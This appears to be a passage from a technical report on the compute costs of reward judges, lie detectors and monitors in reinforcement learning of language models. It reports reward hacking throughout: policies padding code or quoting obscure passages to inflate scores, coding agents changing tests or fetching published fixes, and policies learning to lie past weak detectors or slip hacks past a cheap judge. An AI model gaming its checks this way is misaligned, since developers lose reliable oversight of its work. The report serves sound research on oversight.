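|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, answer-only | 0 | $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 12.5% |
| 4B, reasoning | 1,000 | $2.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 21% |
| 14B, answer-only | 0 | $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 44% |
| 14B, reasoning | 1,000 | $7.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 73% |
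| 70B, answer-only | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 219% |

At these lengths, reasoning increases the number of operations a judge uses by two thirds. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons still uses less than half as many operations as a 14-billion-parameter judge that doesn't.

A judge adds a larger percentage to the policy's compute when the trainer discards samples. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, so many developers drop such groups before the training step. The judge still has to grade them, because its scores determine which groups the trainer drops. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, *Divergent Paths* (2026) found that generation accounted for 89% of the operations, compared with 25% in the example above. If generation's share were 89% in our example, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge would add 74% to the policy's compute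 instead of 21%, and the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge would add 156% instead of 44%.

Computing the reward can take up almost the whole compute budget. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to suggest concepts that help a larger, frozen model solve problems. Scoring eight sets of suggestions for one problem takes 1,024 answers from the large model and 1,024 calls to a judge.

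### Why the real bill is different

Operation counts are only a rough guide to cost. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), which uses the same method, describes its figures as normalized estimates, not measurements of hardware use. The counts are least reliable for mixture-of-experts models and judges that reason.

Researchers estimate a mixture-of-experts model's compute from its active parameters alone, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does. Qwen3-235B, the standard monitor in Wong and colleagues' experiments, has 22 billion active parameters. As an answer-only judge, it would add 69% to the compute used by the 8-billion-parameter policy, while a dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would add 734%. But the developer still has to keep all 235 billion parameters in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes,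 which requires six 80-gigabyte processors.

Plesner and colleagues' two judges show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained a much better policy than the dense 4-billion-parameter judge. By the formula, it would also add less compute for our example policy (9% against 12.5%), but it needs more than seven times as much memory.

Reasoning is slow because a model has to write its text one token at a time, although it can read a whole answer in parallel. For each new token, the processor fetches the model's active parameters from memory. An A100, a common data-centre processor, fetches about 2 terabytes per second. A 4-billion-parameter judge takes up 8 gigabytes, so each token of reasoning takes at least 4 milliseconds, or 4 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Reading the 1,500 tokens of prompt and answer takes about 0.04 seconds, since the A100 performs about $3 \times 10^{14}$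 operations per second.

Servers reduce this waste by grading many answers at once, so one fetch serves all of them. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from this because different answers use different parts of the model. Operation counts therefore tend to understate how expensive reasoning judges and mixture-of-experts judges are to run.

Several verifiers can also share most of their computation. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), which uses verifiers to guide a model's search for an answer, considers two verifiers built from the same 7-billion-parameter model that differ only in the last 4 of 28 layers. Running both takes about as much computation as running one 8-billion-parameter model, rather than a 14-billion-parameter one. The paper also notes that developers often choose verifiers smaller than the model being guided.

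### What two research groups paid

Liu and colleagues used 32 A100s to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 processor-hours, half of them for the judge. By the operation count, a judge with 8 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens should add only about 42% to the compute used for a policy of the same size. The even split was their default, so the judge may not have kept all its processors busy. They made no reasoning judge larger than 8 billion parameters because of the cost.

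Their reported settings imply that training the judge took roughly another 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, or 10% to 20% of a policy run, not counting the gold evaluator's labels. One judge can serve many policies, so this extra compute matters less to a developer who trains policies often.

Comparing answers in pairs took much more compute than scoring them one at a time. A group of 8 answers needs 8 scores but contains 28 pairs, and a group of 16 contains 120 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

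Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, measured what policies gained from a larger verifier. They trained policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents. The policy earned reward for a correct answer in the right format, plus a bonus for quoting useful passages. To calculate the bonus, a frozen Qwen3 model measured how predictable the quoted passage $s$ was with and without the question $x$ and the document $c$:

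$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}(s \mid x, c)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability per token, so a passage that is hard to guess without the document but easy with it gets a high bonus. The verifier generates no text, which keeps its compute use down. The table gives scores on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long texts. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that the verifier reads all of the policy's input and output exactly once.

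| Verifier | 8B policy | 4B policy | Increase in cost, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 30.4 | – |
| 1.7B | 34.6 | 35.1 | 5% |
| 4B | 36.2 | 35.4 | 12.5% |
| 32B | 36.8 | 36.1 | 100% |

For the larger policy, each doubling of the verifier's size added 1.3 points between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only 0.2 points between 4 and 32 billion. Yu and colleagues therefore chose the 4-billion-parameter verifier. The gain above 4 billion may be noise, since one trained policy's score ranged from 35.8 to 37.8 when they tested it three times with different random seeds.

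These scores measure task performance, not hacking, so a larger verifier might give protection that they don't reflect. Another *LongR* experiment bears on hacking more directly. When the bonus was the absolute drop in $\mathcal{L}$ instead of the relative one, the 8-billion-parameter policy tended to quote long or obscure passages, which increased its reward, and it scored 32.4. Dividing by $\mathcal{L}(s)$ raised the score to 36.2 with the same verifier and no extra compute, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 from making the verifier eight times as large.

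### When extra training is the alternative

A developer could spend money on more training steps instead of a larger verifier, but extra steps make a policy worse once it has started to exploit its verifier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the last 250 of 450 steps used more than half of the budget and lowered the policy's HealthBench score.

The stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, has only about 5 billion active parameters. Using it as an answer-only judge would add about 16% to the cost of our example policy, although checking each criterion of a rubric separately could multiply this figure. Even at several times that cost, it would have been a better use of the budget than 250 harmful training steps. A developer who could recognise when the score had peaked would avoid those steps without the stronger verifier, whose only benefit would then be its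 higher peak.

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) compared a verifier against extra data more directly, without reinforcement learning. The team collected 19,050 attempts at writing whole software projects and had an agent evaluate them. They then fine-tuned a model on different selections of these attempts and tested it on new projects, with network access disabled to prevent cheating. The model scored 11.4 before fine-tuning.

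| Training data | Attempts | Training steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 426 | 21.6 |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 426 | 23.5 |
| Everything | 19,050 | 600 | 24.8 |

Training on the evaluator's selection worked better than training on a random selection of the same size. Training on the full set, which was twice as large, did slightly better still but took about 40% more training steps. Extra data could replace the evaluator here because fine-tuning on a fixed set gives the model no chance to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, however, more samples from the policy would include more of its hacks.

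### Expensive checks only where they are needed

A developer can also run a cheap verifier on everything and pay for a better one only when the cheap one flags an answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested such a scheme, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Each of their 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the facts.

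The lie detector is a probe on a language model's internal activations, and it scores every reply. Flagged replies go to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers a convincing lie to the truth. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers by giving a truthful reply 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, then trained the policy against it.

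Let $n$ be the number of replies, $b$ the share that are lies, $c$ the share of lies the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. If training the detector takes $n_0$ known lies, the scheme needs

$$\frac{n_0}{b} + n\,\big[\,bc + (1-b)f\,\big]$$

expensive labels. The first term is the cost of finding the lies in a random sample, and the second is the cost of reviewing flags. Cundy and Gleave worked through three cases with 120,000 replies and a detector that catches 80% of lies.

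| Share of lies | Lies used to train the detector | False alarms | Expensive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 |

When lies are rare, most of the expensive labels go into finding examples for the detector (30,000 of the 40,680 in the second case). A worse detector that needs fewer examples is then the better choice, even though it raises five times as many false alarms.

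The alternative is to check replies at random. If the expensive labeller checks a share $q$ of them, a lie earns $2 - 3q$ points on average. This is less than the truth earns only when $q$ is above one third, so random checks would take 40,000 labels to make lying unprofitable. SOLiD saves more than half of those labels in the third case and none in the first two.

This calculation assumes that the policy doesn't learn which lies the detector misses. It also implies that honest replies should get a higher average reward than lies whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, it lied in more than 85% of its replies if the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% of lies. In one run with a detector that caught 95%, the policy lied in 8% of replies. A strong KL penalty also kept the policy honest with a weaker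 detector. So did DPO, which trained the policy on a fixed set of replies and so gave it less chance to explore.

### What happened when SOLiD grew

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of the Llama policies' replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% at the smallest size to 14% at the largest, or about 2.3 percentage points per doubling of model size. The trend was weaker with less sensitive detectors.

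The detector, the reward model and the policy all came from the same language model, so all three grew together. The result suggests that oversight can keep pace with a growing policy, but it doesn't show what a larger detector would do for a policy of fixed size. The detector also may not be the main reason larger models lied less, since they already lied less after the initial fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began.

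False alarms were the main threat to the savings. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their detector, when set to catch 90% of lies, flagged 0.3% of honest Llama replies and 1.9% of honest Qwen replies. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A detector trained on replies written by other companies' models also flagged more than half of the honest replies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself.

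The same arithmetic applies to two language-model judges. Suppose a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge grades every answer from our 8-billion-parameter policy and passes suspicious ones to a 70-billion-parameter judge. If 10% of answers are hacks and the small judge catches 90% of them, its false-alarm rate determines the total compute.

| False alarms of the small judge | Answers sent to the large judge | Increase in cost |
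|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 36% |
| 14% | 22% | 60% |
| 43% | 48% | 117% |
| 67% | 69% | 164% |

Using the large judge on every answer would add 219% to the cost. If it grades only the answers that the small judge flags, and few of those are false alarms, the two judges together add less than the 44% that a single 14-billion-parameter judge would, and the flagged answers get a much better check. But the large judge never grades the 10% of hacks that the small one misses, and a policy in training would learn to produce more of those.

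A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged reply a low reward without consulting the expensive labeller. In the first of the three cases, this would save 48,600 of the 54,600 expensive labels. Cundy and Gleave saw early signs that lying increased again when the detector was so sensitive that it flagged many honest replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase, even at false-alarm rates up to about 50%. They didn't test whether punishing so many honest replies made the policy less useful.

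### Updating the verifier as the policy changes

A developer can also keep the verifier small and revise it whenever the policy finds a new exploit. *The Verification Horizon* describes such a system for agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The agent earns reward when its fix passes a set of tests. It can cheat by changing the tests or by searching for the fix that the project published. Before monitoring began, agents retrieved published fixes in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts.

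The monitor checks the full record of each attempt (commands, network requests, files opened and edited) against a list of suspicious patterns, and the trainer reduces the reward when the monitor finds a match. After each stretch of training, the researchers sample attempts from the current policy, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in these samples, and any that recur go on the list for the next stretch.

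| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Clean solutions became about 50% more common, but the total share of attempts that passed the tests fell from 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that monitoring made the agent worse.

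The monitor supplied all the hack counts, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean solution. The experiment also has no run with a fixed list, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from updating the list. The paper gives no costs, but the design is economical because the reviewing agent examines only a sample of attempts, once per stretch of training.

The same paper compared four models as evaluators of whole software projects. Given up to four versions of a project, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best one 70% of the time, Qwen 3.7 Plus 67%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 63% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55%. In a separate test with one model, revising the instructions raised accuracy from 58% to 67%, but a more detailed revision then lowered it to 60%. Better instructions thus improved accuracy about as much as a better model did. Both differences are imprecise, because the accuracy of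 Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

In web design, the researchers gave the judge better evidence. Policies trained against a judge that saw only source code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Policies trained against a judge that saw recordings of the page in use were better, and their code didn't keep getting longer. Letting an agent explore each page freely would have cost too much, so a model planned all the clicks in advance and a program carried them out.

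### Oversight's share of the budget as policies grow

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. Its long-run cost depends on whether the verifier has to grow with the policy. If a verifier increases the cost of training by a fraction $a$, oversight makes up $a/(1+a)$ of the total. In the table, the policy and the reasoning judge both start at 8 billion parameters, and the token counts stay fixed.

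| Policy | Oversight share, judge as large as the policy | Oversight share, judge fixed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 29% | 29% |
| 80B | 29% | 4% |
| 800B | 29% | 0.4% |

If the judge must be as large as the policy, oversight takes a constant share of a growing budget, which a developer can plan for. If the judge had to be ten times as large as the policy, the share would be 81%, and the developer of the world's largest policy would have no such judge. If the judge can stay the same size as the policy grows, its share of the budget soon becomes negligible.

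Wang's pairings of policies and judges are tentative evidence for the cheaper scenario, but Kenton and colleagues' policy hacked a fixed judge that it had surpassed. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve. If that is right, the table's last column omits the cost of updating the verifier.

Updates would take little computation. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter judge takes the same number of operations however large the policy is. At the upper estimate for Liu and colleagues' judges, one retraining takes about 20% as much computation as a training run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. For a policy 100 times as large, trained on the same number of samples, one retraining would take about 0.2% as much computation as the training run, and ten would take about 2%.

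Correct labels would be harder to obtain, because each update needs examples of the policy's newest exploits, and someone or something has to recognise them. In SOLiD's second case, finding known lies already took about three quarters of the expensive labels, even assuming a labeller who is never fooled. When the policy is more capable than anyone available to check its work, a developer may be unable to buy correct labels at any price. A larger verifier is then worth using if it can recognise exploits that cheaper checks miss, even if it grades only a small sample of the answers.
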